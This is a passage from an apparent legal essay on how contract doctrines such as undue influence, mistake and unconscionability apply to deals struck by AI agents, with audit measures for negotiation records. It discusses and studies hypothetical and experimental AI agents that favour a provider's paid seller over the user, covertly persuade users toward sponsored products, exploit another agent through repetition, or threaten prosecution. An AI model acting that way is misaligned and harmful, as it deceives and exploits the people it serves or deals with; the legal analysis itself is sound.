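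In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law presumes trust and does not let anyone disprove it. The claimant must still show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Without that requirement, as Nicholls pointed out, the law would presume undue influence whenever a child gave a parent a Christmas present.

An undue influence claim between the café and the bakery fails at the first step because their agents are bargaining at arm's length, and neither business has any reason to think the other's agent is acting in its interests. A friendly tone doesn't change that, although the officials who visited Odorizzi's apartment also said they were helping him.

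Some commercial relationships are less clear. Suppose the bakery lets its flour supplier's AI agent monitor its stock and place orders automatically. The supplier is now managing part of the bakery's business as well as selling to it. If the agent orders six months' worth of flour when the bakery can use only one month's worth before it spoils, the order calls for an explanation, and the supplier should have to give one.

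### An agent that picks the dearer offer

The relationship between users and their own agents fits the trust route better. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that supplies the agent has a deal with that seller. The user sees a price below the limit and never learns of the $425 offer.

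A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Riedl and Desai point out that the goals computer scientists usually set for AI models, to be helpful, honest and harmless, do not include this duty. The agent in their example completed the task within budget and may have said nothing false.

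Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, uses "shadow principals" to mean the developers that build and market an agent and keep influencing it while it supposedly acts for the user. Their influence is partial and hard to see. Lee argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with shadow principals and should adapt its existing ones. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, extend the term to advertisers and others who shape what an agent does. They note that the better an agent serves users, the more they trust it and the more they lose if it acts against their interests.

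Providers have a commercial reason to take advantage of this. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) observes that a more capable assistant can make advertising more valuable because it better understands what the user wants. Google, for example, says it uses both the user's query and the generated answer to serve advertisements in its AI search summaries.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well such influence works on people. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one to receive, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. When a search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of participants chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8 percent chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2 percent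 did, and only 22.3 percent of that group reported noticing any bias.

A visible "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered the rate to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. When told to hide its intent, the chatbot was less persuasive, at 40.7 percent, but only 14.6 percent of people noticed anything.

These people were choosing a free book, and the sponsored books were no worse on average because the researchers had picked them at random. After learning which books had been sponsored, only a net 5 percent or so of those in the persuasion groups switched from keeping their book to taking a dollar. So the experiment shows strong influence but not much harm. The House of Lords has confirmed that a claimant in English law can prove undue influence without showing a disadvantage. But the presumption of undue influence arises only when a transaction calls for an explanation,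 and the choice of a free book hardly does.

The $450 purchase is harder to classify. The extra $25 is about 6 percent, and shoppers seldom demand reasons for a difference that small. But the agent had two offers for the same item and took the more expensive one. Unless the $450 seller offered something better, such as faster delivery, an ordinary motive does not explain that choice. In practice, the user may have trouble finding out that the agent had a choice.

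Advertising labels may also weaken users' legal claims. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which disclosing advertising made people trust an AI less, because it seemed less neutral. A user who trusted the assistant less has a weaker case for the presumption of undue influence. If the book experiment is a guide, a provider could add the label and still keep most of its sales.

Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short instruction from the user removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested, except for harmful sponsored products. That makes the influence look less like domination, but the instruction only helps users who already suspect that the recommendations are biased.

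### Persuasion by someone outside the contract

Even a user who proves disloyalty faces a further obstacle in claiming undue influence if the agent bought the item without asking, because nobody persuaded the user of anything. The user's complaint is then that the agent misused its authority, and undue influence doesn't describe that complaint well. The doctrine fits better when the agent recommends the $450 offer and the user clicks to accept.

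The other obstacle is that the buyer's contract is with the seller, while the influence came from the provider. Section 177 still lets the buyer avoid the contract unless the seller acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the undue influence, and gave value or materially relied on the deal. An innocent shop that has delivered the goods will therefore normally keep the sale, but one that paid the provider to steer buyers toward it will find good faith harder to show.

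LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller* describes a similar arrangement between people. A woman with a known history of psychiatric illness sold land at a grossly inadequate price, without independent advice, after several people secretly acting for the buyers urged her to sell. The court held the contract voidable. An assistant that takes a seller's money while appearing to advise the buyer resembles those secret agents, though a healthy adult who overpays by $25 is a much less sympathetic victim.

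In England, a buyer could traditionally undo a sale because of a third party's wrong only if the seller knew about it. The House of Lords made an exception for guarantees such as those in *Etridge*. A bank must take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, because it can see at once that she receives no direct financial benefit and that such transactions carry a substantial risk of abuse. A shopper gets the goods, so an ordinary sale would not normally alert the shop to a possible wrong.

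### Rizzi and Skead's proposal

Marco Rizzi and Natalie Skead proposed in 2020 to adapt undue influence to contracts that algorithms help to make. According to Cheong and Zou, Rizzi and Skead reject the view that such software is a mere tool because machine-learning systems take an active part in negotiating and setting terms, and the people who use them often give up a good deal of control. Undue influence seems a natural doctrine to adapt, since it already protects people who let somebody else manage their affairs.

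Critics dispute that AI agents are autonomous. Eliza Mik argues that people who call software autonomous confuse automation with self-government. Jeannie Paterson and Elise Bant accept that these systems are complex and adaptive, but say they do not make autonomous decisions in the sense that agency law requires. They also warn that calling software an agent could let a business avoid liability for the software's unexpected results.

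Despite this criticism, the proposal can work if courts examine the influence of the company that provides the assistant. A user who follows the assistant's advice is trusting that company, which chose how to train the assistant and whose money to accept. Judges would not have to decide whether the assistant has a mind, and the company could not blame the assistant for the result.

A more serious difficulty is that giving up control to one's own software does not give the other side any influence. The bakery's owner let her agent decide the price, but she placed no trust in the café. A presumption based on her loss of control would make the café answer for a relationship it had no part in. Such a presumption works better against a provider that profits from the sale, or a marketplace that supplies both agents and promises to match people fairly.

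Handing decisions to software is also becoming routine, so a presumption based on that alone would cover millions of purchases. The second requirement in *Etridge*, that the transaction call for explanation, would exclude most of them, such as buying printer paper at the usual price. But it would also exclude most small overcharges, from which shadow principals are likely to make their money.

### Could an AI give independent advice?

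Independent advice is the usual way to rebut the presumption of undue influence. It does not always work, because a person may understand a deal perfectly and still be under someone's influence. Whether the advice freed the person from that influence is a question of fact, so a court could consider advice from an AI.

Lord Nicholls expected a solicitor to explain the documents and their practical consequences, discuss how serious the risks are and whether the wife has other assets, make clear that the choice is hers, and ask whether she wants to proceed or negotiate. An AI can do all this patiently and in plain language. He also required a face-to-face meeting without the husband. A chat on a shared family tablet would not satisfy that requirement, because the software cannot tell who is sitting beside her.

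The adviser must also be free of any interest that would affect the advice. An assistant whose provider earns a commission if the deal goes ahead fails this test, even if its explanation is accurate. Lord Nicholls allowed a solicitor who also acted for the husband to advise the wife, largely because a separate solicitor would add to the cost. An AI adviser from an unconnected provider might cost a few cents, so the cost argument for sharing an adviser would be much weaker.

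But his reasoning also depended on the solicitor being responsible for the advice. The solicitor owes duties to the wife alone when advising her, and she can sue if the advice is careless, which is why a bank can ordinarily rely on the solicitor's written confirmation. An AI owes no such duties, and its provider's terms may exclude liability for bad advice. A court could reasonably treat a conversation with an AI as evidence that the wife understood the deal, but refuse to let the bank rely on a confirmation generated by the software. The certificates in *Stubbings* show that such a document may be worth little even when professionals sign it.

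A second AI could review the price before the bakery's agent accepts it. If the reviewer is another copy of the same model, it may give way after the same forty reminders, even if it is independent of the café. A different model that sees only the final terms, not the messages that led to them, would come closer to the outside adviser the courts had in mind.

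## Whose knowledge and intent count when software makes the deal

Suppose the café's owner told his agent to get as much as it could for the oven and went to bed. During the night the agent found that the bakery's agent gives in to repetition, sent its forty reminders and closed the deal at $8,900. Nobody at the café knew about the flaw, the reminders or the price until morning.

This helps the café, because outside Canada the tests for exploitation depend heavily on what the stronger side knew. The Australian judges in *Kakavas* required a predatory state of mind, and the American judge in *Jones* gave weight to what the freezer sellers knew about their customers. If a person must actually have known, a business that lets software negotiate unsupervised can hardly exploit anyone under these tests. Whether a person must have known depends on attribution, the rules that decide whose knowledge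 and intent count as those of a contracting party.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The fullest court ruling on the problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Its program placed about 98 percent of the market-making orders, the standing offers that let other people buy and sell at any time. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the existing offers dwindled.

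On 19 April, because there were few orders on the market, the exchange's software flagged two customers as no longer able to cover their loans of Ether, a cryptocurrency. It automatically bought Ether on their behalf at the best price available. The cheapest offers left came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether when there were too few orders to calculate one. The market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades, the customers paid roughly 3,092 Bitcoin for Ether worth about 12. That was more Bitcoin than they had, so their accounts went negative.

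Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake, which has two versions in Singapore law. At common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. In equity, it is voidable if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Under either version, the judges had to decide what B2C2 knew when the trades were made, although nobody there was watching at the time.

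### The programmer's state of mind

Four of the five judges examined the programmer's knowledge and intent. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its price of 10 Bitcoin could be traced to Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of the code. The majority therefore asked whether Boonen, when he set that price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of the mistake.

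The trial judge found that he did not. He had started with a much higher number, then cut it to 50 and later to 10. The software needed some price to keep running, and a high one would protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and he had never considered forced purchases for borrowers. The trial judge called his programming opportunistic but not sinister. The majority added that the common-law defense also failed because the customers' mistake was about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract.

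Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticized the trial judgment for crediting a programmer with knowledge of a mistake that nobody had made yet. But they also saw that the obvious alternative, testing knowledge at the moment of contracting, would make anyone who trades by algorithm immune. The majority answered that a programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake, not its details. It also took into account knowledge gained after the programming, up to the moment of the contract, so someone who discovers the other side's mistake in that period and leaves the software running to profit from it has the necessary knowledge.

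That extension is the part of the ruling most useful against an AI agent's user. If the café's owner had read the records of earlier sales, seen that certain buyers' agents give in to repetition, and kept his own agent running for that reason, it would not matter that nobody had programmed the tactic.

### What a trader would have seen

Lord Mance's dissent began with an email that Boonen sent to Quoine's support team at 6:15 on the morning after the trades, saying he had detected a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to count. Lord Mance thought it showed what any reasonable trader would have known at once, and he would have judged the contract by that standard. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords". He would also have made the trades voidable rather than void, to protect anyone who had since bought the Bitcoin in good faith.

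The majority found it artificial to imagine a human check that the parties had chosen to do without. The parties had committed themselves to whatever their programs agreed on, and neither had bargained for a right to review the result.

Lord Mance's approach would catch the oven sale at $14,000, since the bakery's agent had written that the oven was worth at most $9,000. At $8,900, a seller would see a buyer making small concessions and settling within 12 percent of the market price, as human buyers often do. So the approach catches obvious breakdowns but would seldom catch a capability gap. It is also a rule about mistake, so it can supply knowledge that nobody had at the time, but not the purpose that exploitation usually requires as well.

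The purpose might arise after the deal is made. Lord Mance thought that keeping a benefit after an error becomes obvious can be as unconscionable as helping to cause the error. Cheong and Zou find some support for this in Australia, where Justice Deane's judgment in *Amadio* refers to retaining the benefit of a deal as well as enforcing it, and two senior judges have since made similar remarks. Rick Bigwood and Pauline Ridge disagree because they see the wrong as the exploitation of impaired consent, which happens when the parties make the deal. If the wider view prevailed, the café's owner could not rely on having been asleep. Once he woke and read about the $14,000, he would have to decide whether to keep it, which might give him a reason to stop reading the messages.

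### When nobody chose the tactic

Boonen typed the number 10 into his program, but nobody typed an instruction to send forty reminders. The company that trained the café's model chose its design and training data but did not directly control what the model learned from them. Cheong and Zou describe ignorance at three levels: developers cannot foresee how a model will behave in new situations, the businesses that deploy it often cannot inspect it, and their customers may not know that a model set their terms.

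The law firm Kingsley Napley wrote in 2019 that the B2C2 case might have been much harder if B2C2's software had decided its own price limits. The trial judge expected the law to develop once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Randomness is a small part of the difficulty, though courts and scholars usually express the problem as a contrast between deterministic and non-deterministic software. AI models often answer the same message differently because they pick each word partly by chance, but a user can largely turn this off. The café's agent would then respond to the same exchange in nearly the same way every time, and its makers still could not have predicted that it would send forty reminders. The question was manageable in *Quoine* because a person had chosen the price and could explain why.

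It also helped that Boonen was a director of B2C2, so nobody doubted that his knowledge was the company's. In the café's case, one company trained the model, another may have turned it into a sales agent, and the café's owner wrote the instructions. The engineers who know most about the model have never heard of the bakery. Harsimar Dhanoa, whose criticism Cheong and Zou report, compares the programmer to a lawyer and the contracting party to a client, and argues that courts should concentrate on what the client knew. This would be particularly sensible when many businesses use the same commercial tool. A court would then examine which agent the café's owner chose, what he told it and what he had noticed about it. In the overnight sale, though, it would find only that he wanted a good price.

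### Reading intent from a system

A High Court of Australia case offers a way to find intent without identifying a person who had it. In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), an online college that had removed two enrollment checks argued that it never intended students to come to harm.

Each student owed the government the fees plus 20 percent. One of the college's checks was to withdraw, before fees became payable, students who had not engaged with their courses and could not be reached. According to extracts from the judgment in barnoldlaw's *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024), the college dropped the checks in September 2015 to reverse a decline in its market share. It knew that more unsuitable students would stay enrolled as a result. *High Court on unconscionable conduct*, by the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery, puts the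 revenue the college claimed for unwitting or unsuitable students at about A$54 million.

Under the traditional rule, restated in the Law Society Journal, a company can think only through the people who act for it. Justice Gordon instead inferred what the college intended from the design of its system. She drew on Bant's theory of Systems Intentionality, which holds that companies reveal and embody their states of mind in their systems, policies and practices (Bant 2025, *Rethinking Corporate Groups*). Justice Edelman reached a similar position. A regulator can prove such a system through a pattern of behavior or direct evidence of the company's internal workings, without naming a guilty manager.

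The theory has strong but incomplete support. Bant counts two of the seven judges as having applied it and thinks two others arguably agreed. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot took a more conventional route, approving the trial judge's analysis, in which knowledge, intention and foreseeable consequences were all relevant. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* tells businesses that if their system foreseeably creates a risk, it is irrelevant whether they intend the risk to materialize. That probably overstates the ruling, because the trial judge thought the situation would have been "quite different" if the college had tried to protect students but misjudged how to do it.

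People at the college also knew what the checks were for. In the companion appeal, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia held the parent company's chief operating officer liable too, because he knew the essential facts. He did not need to know that they amounted to unconscionable conduct. The case therefore did not raise the harder problem with AI agents, which is a system whose dangers no human has noticed.

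Suppose the café's sales agent came with a setting that stopped it from making the same point more than three times. The owner notices that he earns more with the setting off, and leaves it off. That resembles the college's conduct, and a court could infer that he wanted the extra money from repetition. If the agent never had such a setting, and he told it only to get a good price, the inference is much weaker. The trial judge in the college case said that seeking one's own advantage is everywhere in legitimate commerce, so a court can infer little from a profit motive alone.

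The college argued that it was unfair to compare its new process with its old one, and that the court should apply only ordinary commercial standards. The judges considered both the comparison and the reasons for the change relevant. As a result, the evidence is stronger against a business that installs a safeguard and then removes it than against one that never installs any. Cheong and Zou would treat failing to install safeguards the same way as removing them if the business recognized the risk.

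The statute behind the case, section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law, also helps claimants because it covers conduct at any stage of a commercial relationship and requires no proof of loss. JD Supra's *Unconscionable conduct under the spotlight* notes that the High Court has not settled whether a claimant needs a special disadvantage, though the appeal court below it has held that one is unnecessary. That holding would help the bakery a good deal, since its weak agent probably does not count as a special disadvantage. The bakery would still have to show conduct far enough outside accepted commercial behavior to offend conscience. That standard is vague, and critics have compared it to an ornithologist's category of "small brown bird", as Justice Edelman recalled in a passage quoted in barnoldlaw's *Birds and unconscionability* (2024).

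English courts have not taken the same approach. Ben Chester Cheong, who is not Zou's co-author, writes that English corporate law has no stable framework for faults spread across an organization.

### What a business should have foreseen

Cheong and Zou want courts to rely less on what anyone actually knew. A customer cannot understand or contest the output of an opaque system, and the system's developers cannot fully predict it. The business between them chose to use the system and profits from it. Mik likewise argues that whoever operates opaque technology should bear its risks.

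They therefore propose relying on constructive knowledge, meaning what a reasonable business in the same position would have known. A court would look at current standards for testing and supervising such systems to decide what a business should have known about the effect on its customers as a class. European Union law, for instance, already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that prevent erroneous orders. A business that ignored foreseeable risks, by offering no explanations, human oversight or way to opt out, might be guilty of exploitation even though nobody intended it.

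Equity would need considerable adjustment to reach that result, so they consider statutes more promising. They think section 21 can apply without proof of knowledge. They also think an American court could treat terms from an opaque algorithm as unfair surprise under section 2-302, and apply the sliding scale if the terms were harsh. Jeannie Paterson and Elise Bant, whom they cite, are more cautious about section 21, observing that a defendant's culpable state of mind still matters a great deal in the decided cases.

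The argument is persuasive for a consumer who faces an insurer's pricing model, but much less so when two businesses use the same model. Suppose the café and the bakery both rent their agents from one supplier, on the same terms. Neither can explain what its agent does, and each chose to use it hoping to save money. If the café should have foreseen that agents of this kind give way to repetition, so should the bakery. The bakery can't point to a gap in understanding between the two, and the principle that operators bear the risks of opaque technology applies to it as well.

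The programmer test from *Quoine* would give an even stranger result, because the same engineers built both agents. If their knowledge counted as the café's, it would also count as the bakery's, and the bakery would be treated as fully informed about the flaw that harmed it.

Identical models can still split the surplus unevenly when one side is in more of a hurry, as they did in Liang and Xu's experiments. But neither the café nor the supplier of a shared model is responsible for the bakery's Friday deadline.

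However, sharing a model could give the café actual knowledge. Suppose the café's owner also uses the model to buy coffee beans. He finds that it overpays whenever a supplier repeats itself, and he adds an instruction to stop this. Later he learns that the bakery's agent uses the same model, and he tells his sales agent to mention the deadline often. He knows the bakery's agent has this weakness because he fixed it in his own, so a court would not need to rely on constructive knowledge.

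Cheong and Zou's proposal would matter more if one of the two businesses were much larger. A national equipment dealer might use the same model as the bakery but train it further on thousands of practice sales. The two agents would then have little in common beyond the model's name, and the dealer could easily have tested how its agent affects small buyers. It seems fair to treat the dealer as knowing what such a test would have shown.

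### Tool or agent

A disagreement about what the software is in law underlies these tests. Mik and others regard the software as a tool, which makes the café responsible for what its agent does. But a tool has no knowledge to attribute to anyone. If the café's agent recorded that the buyer concedes after each reminder, the café holds that information only as it would hold a letter that nobody in its office has read.

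Lauren Henry Scholz disagrees. According to Cheong and Zou, she argues that an algorithm that takes important decisions out of direct human control can be understood only as a constructive agent, meaning the law treats it as an agent for the purpose of making contracts. This would help the bakery, because the law normally treats a principal as knowing what a human agent learns on the job. If a salesman employed by the café had noticed the bakery's weakness and exploited it all night, the owner could not use being asleep as a defense. It is hard to see why using software instead should protect him.

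Deborah DeMott, a scholar of agency law, warned in 2026 against assuming that agency law applies to software because it is called an "agent". Computer scientists use the word for software that pursues a goal. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person (the principal), owes that person loyalty and can be sued for disloyalty. The law treats principals as knowing what their agents know partly because agents have a duty to pass on what they learn, and a program has no such duty.

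Despite her warning, courts could borrow one rule of agency law without the rest. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that attribution through agency law can achieve the practical results that others expect from making AI systems legal persons, without treating those systems as conscious or giving them moral standing. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law more modestly, to identify the problems that such software creates. Without deciding whether the software knows anything, a court that preferred to call it a tool could still hold that a business may not deny knowing what its negotiating software detected and acted on.

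The choice of approach largely decides the overnight sale, in which the café's agent found the flaw by itself.

| Approach | What the court examines | Did the café know of the flaw or intend to exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* majority | The people who programmed or ran the agent, up to the contract | No |
| Lord Mance | What a reasonable seller would have thought, given all the facts | Probably not at $8,900; yes at $14,000 |
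| Systems approach | How the café set up its agent, and any changes | Not unless the setup favored such tactics |
| Constructive knowledge | What the café should have foreseen | Perhaps, but the bakery should have foreseen it too |
| Constructive agent | What the agent itself detected | Yes |

Only the last approach clearly establishes the café's knowledge, which is just one part of the bakery's claim. If the bakery has no special disadvantage, the café can keep the money no matter how much it knew about its agent.

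### Whose judgment has to be impaired

The same question arises on the bakery's side, where it is unclear whether the software or the owner has to be at a disadvantage. The software was vulnerable to repetition, but the owner was of sound mind.

The judges in *Quoine* all looked for a mistaken human or firm, but disagreed about which one. The trial judge held that the mistaken party had to be the person for whom the computer placed the order. He found such a mistake because a co-founder of one customer testified that his firm had never contemplated trading at such prices. Lord Mance thought it odd to focus on the customers when Quoine's computer had placed their orders, and he would have asked what Quoine believed. No judge treated the software as the mistaken party, and the majority thought the programs that made the trades had worked exactly as designed.

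If a court considers only the principal's judgment, the bakery loses, because its owner understood that she was delegating a purchase. A man with dementia whose phone assistant buys him an overpriced mattress would have a better claim, since his condition also affects his ability to choose an assistant and check what it does. This test suits a doctrine that exists to protect vulnerable people. It works less well for a company that has handed all its purchasing to software, because no human judgment goes into any particular deal, so there is none to be impaired.

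Considering only the software's judgment would be worse, because it would reward buyers for using weak agents and help principals who were never in danger. If the bakery's owner reviews every purchase above $5,000 and approved this one with the facts in front of her, her agent's susceptibility to repetition should not matter much.

The bakery could also argue from the Australian reasoning that if a company's systems can be evidence that it intended to exploit someone, they should also count as evidence that it could not protect itself. The argument seems fair, but a court would have to look at the whole system, including the owner's decision to let the agent spend up to $9,000 without asking her. That evidence might suggest carelessness more than incapacity. The Singapore Court of Appeal has said that carelessness alone does not rule out relief for mistake in equity, though judges may weigh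 it. Lord Mance pointed out that the trades would have been just as absurd if a mouse had eaten through Quoine's cable.

The answer also affects what the café must know. The café can reasonably assume that a strange concession comes from an owner who badly wants the oven, unless it has reason to think that nobody at the bakery is checking. That assumption would be harder to defend if the bakery's agent had told the café that it could accept any price without approval.

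Vincent Ooi has suggested a rule that avoids much of this inquiry. As Cheong and Zou describe it, whoever deploys software bears the risk that it fails, unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake. Under that rule, the bakery would probably have to pay $8,900, because nothing in the price or the messages revealed a mistake. It could get out of the sale at $14,000, where the mistake was obvious.

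## Using the tests to audit AI negotiations

Courts apply these tests only after somebody complains, and people with a weak AI agent tend not to notice that they have grounds to complain. An auditor could apply the same tests to negotiation records without waiting for a complaint. The auditor might be a firm checking its own purchasing agent, a marketplace checking its sellers, or a regulator.

An auditor sorts thousands of deals into a few that a person should examine and many that need no attention, while a judge has to decide whether one contract stands. A check can therefore be useful in an audit even if it is often wrong, as long as the auditor knows whether it tends to flag fair deals or miss exploitative ones.

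### Turning the legal elements into checks

The checks in this table restate legal tests, so a flagged deal might interest a court.

| Legal element | Inputs | What the auditor measures | Flag | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppression | Seller's instructions; other offers | Which terms the seller's agent could change | No term could change and no other seller was available | Treats haggling for show as real |
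| Surprise | Terms as displayed; log of what the agent read | Whether each harsh clause reached the buyer's agent in time | A clause arrived late or was unreadable | Passes a clause that the agent read but never reported |
| Harsh price | Price; market price that day | Price divided by market price | 2 or more | Flags high prices with good reasons; misses harsh clauses |
| Special disadvantage | Messages; seller's own test results | Signs that the buyer's agent could not judge the deal, and what the seller knew of them | The seller saw a plain sign and went ahead | Mistakes an eager buyer for a defective agent |
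| Duress | Messages; any earlier contract | Whether refusing would have cost the victim something it was entitled to | An improper threat and no reasonable alternative | Mistakes a firm offer for a threat |
| Undue influence | Recommendations; payments to the agent's provider | Whether someone the buyer trusted gained from the choice | The agent chose the dearer of two equal offers and its provider was paid | Misses influence built in during training |

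The price cut-off of 2 is a choice. German courts begin to presume wrongdoing at roughly that level, but American courts refuse to set a specific cut-off.

Two of the six checks, those for special disadvantage and duress, depend on what the agents wrote to each other. An AI model could read the transcripts cheaply, but it would also need to see any earlier contract, because a refusal to sell can be a threat if the seller had already agreed to sell.

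An auditor can measure the offers without interpreting any words. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits each side's offers to an S-shaped curve and proposes two numbers, one for the timing of concessions and one for how rigidly a side holds its position. An auditor might have used numbers like these to flag the bakery's negotiation if its offers had stalled and then climbed as the reminders accumulated. Conceding late is lawful, though, so the numbers could only help an auditor decide which transcripts to read first.

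### Three measures that courts do not use

Three more measures come from economics and the experiments. They are auditing tools, and none restates a rule of contract law.

The first is the seller's share of the surplus. Let *p* be the price, *c* the seller's reservation price and *v* the buyer's. The seller's share is

(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*).

The measure is 0 when the buyer gets the whole surplus and 1 when the seller does. *E-Commerce Bench* scores its simulated purchases similarly, but from the buyer's side. The measure does not reflect how much money is involved. If *c* is $7,950 and *v* is $8,050, a price of $8,045 gives the seller 95 percent of the surplus, but an even split would have saved the buyer only $45.

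The second measure, the individual-irrationality check, tests whether either side would have done better with no deal. The same fraction shows this, since the buyer lost if it is above 1 and the seller lost if it is below 0. Such deals often reveal a defect in the loser's own software.

The check is harder for contracts that take time to perform. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), pairs of AI agents negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out under uncertain conditions. In one setting, only 3 of 9 pairings of models made contracts that benefited both sides. An auditor would have to estimate what such a contract was worth to each side across the possible outcomes, because the price alone is a poor measure of that. The agents also left out clauses for unexpected events unless prompted, so a contract that looks profitable on average may not cover cancellation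 of the catered event.

The third is the equal-agent rerun. The auditor runs it many times and compares the real price with the median of the results.

### One oven at two prices

Suppose the bakery drops out and a pizzeria wants the café's oven. The café would accept $6,000, and the pizzeria would pay up to $10,000. Similar ovens sell for $8,000, and the median price in equal-agent reruns is $8,100. The table shows how two possible prices would score.

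| Measure | Basis | At $9,800 | At $16,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's share of the surplus | New | 95% | 263% |
| Price over market | Law | 1.225 | 2.06 |
| Buyer's gain or loss | New | $200 gain | $6,500 loss |
| Price over rerun median | New | 1.21 | 2.04 |

At $9,800, the café takes $3,800 of the $4,000 surplus, but the price is only 22.5 percent above market and the pizzeria is still slightly better off than with no deal. If the transcript contains only offers and counteroffers, the sale is probably lawful in every country discussed so far. The result is still useful to the pizzeria because an agent as capable as the café's would typically have saved it about $1,700, which is a reason to get a better agent rather than hire a lawyer.

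Every measure flags a price of $16,500. It is 2.06 times the market price, just past the point where Austrian law lets a buyer cancel, and $6,500 above the pizzeria's limit. An American court would still ask how the price came about. The pizzeria's agent must have ignored its instructions, and perhaps nobody at the café could have known that. An auditor should therefore check the messages for any sign that the pizzeria's agent revealed its limit, as the bakery's agent did before agreeing to $14,000.

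### The same price with a threat

In another version of the $9,800 deal, the café's agent sends one additional message, writing that the café will have the pizzeria's owner prosecuted for paying his cooks off the books unless the pizzeria accepts this price. The pizzeria's agent accepts.

The four numbers stay the same, including the seller's 95 percent share and the price 22.5 percent above market. But a threat of prosecution is improper under the *Restatement* whatever terms result, so the pizzeria can probably escape the contract if the threat induced it and left no reasonable alternative. At $8,000, exactly the market price, the two sides would split the surplus equally and no measure of the outcome would indicate a problem, but the contract would still be voidable.

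An auditor can test whether the threat mattered by rerunning the exchange between the original agents with and without it, as in the bakery's case. If the pizzeria's agent accepts $9,800 in 72 of 100 runs with the threat and in 9 of 100 without it, the same formula gives a chance of 1 − 9/72, or 87.5 percent, that the threat caused the acceptance.

An audit that examined only deals with suspicious prices would miss this sale at $8,000, so the check for threats has to cover every transcript, including those with ordinary prices. The measures of price and surplus can then help an auditor decide which of the remaining deals a person should review.

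### How far to trust a rerun

To rerun the pizzeria's negotiation, an auditor gives both sides the same model, one that was available on the day of the deal. The auditor keeps the principals' instructions unchanged, including any deadline, because a buyer's hurry is not a difference in ability between the agents. The agents then negotiate from the first message, perhaps several hundred times.

The spread of the results matters as much as the median. If only 1 rerun in 100 reaches $9,800, luck is a poor explanation for the price, but if 20 in 100 do, the pizzeria may have had a good agent and an unlucky result. Liang and Xu warn that single deals vary noticeably by chance even with flagship models, and Anthropic ran two copies of each version of its office market for the same reason.

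More reruns reduce this kind of error. If rerun prices typically vary by about $600 around their average, the median of 25 reruns will be off by roughly $150, and the median of 400 by roughly $40. But more reruns don't remove the effect of the choice of model, which can be far larger. When each flagship model in Liang and Xu's experiments negotiated with its own copies, so that the two sides were evenly matched, the buyer's share of the surplus was 38 percent for GPT-5.2, 54 percent for Gemini-3-Pro and 91 percent for Qwen3-Max. If those shares carried over to the oven, the "fair" price would be about $8,480, $7,840 or $6,340, depending on the model.

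An auditor should therefore use several models and report the range. The $9,800 price is well above all three figures, so the auditor would find that the pizzeria overpaid whichever model they used. If the price had been $8,300, that finding would depend on the choice of model, and a court should give it little weight.

The software around the model also affects the result. In the simulations in *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), models without supporting software tended to repeat the same outcome, even when given more room to write. Outcomes varied once a model could keep its own notes on the negotiation. One series of 90 runs with Google's Gemini, at different levels of reasoning effort, produced no agreements. Rerunning a negotiation with the same model but different software could therefore be useless for an audit.

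An auditor rerunning a negotiation has to decide whether to keep the original opening offer or let the new agents choose their own. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that opening offers largely determined the final agreements, even when an agent had correctly worked out what the other side wanted. If the auditor keeps the café's real opening offer of, say, $12,000, the reruns will drift toward it and the capability gap will look small. If the new agents choose their own, the rerun will also count the benefit of a bold first offer, which is a lawful tactic. Letting them choose seems better, because choosing an opening is part of an agent's skill, but the auditor should report which method was used.

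A scripted negotiator might be a more stable benchmark, because it will give the same results in five years, even after the company behind the original model has withdrawn that model. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, simple hand-written programs that made unprompted concessions as time ran out reached agreements where the bare models failed. A simple rule of thumb also outperformed the AI agents in the catering experiment. But a script shows what a competent program would have paid, so the capability gap accounts for only part of the difference between that price and the actual one.

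### Auditing against an equilibrium

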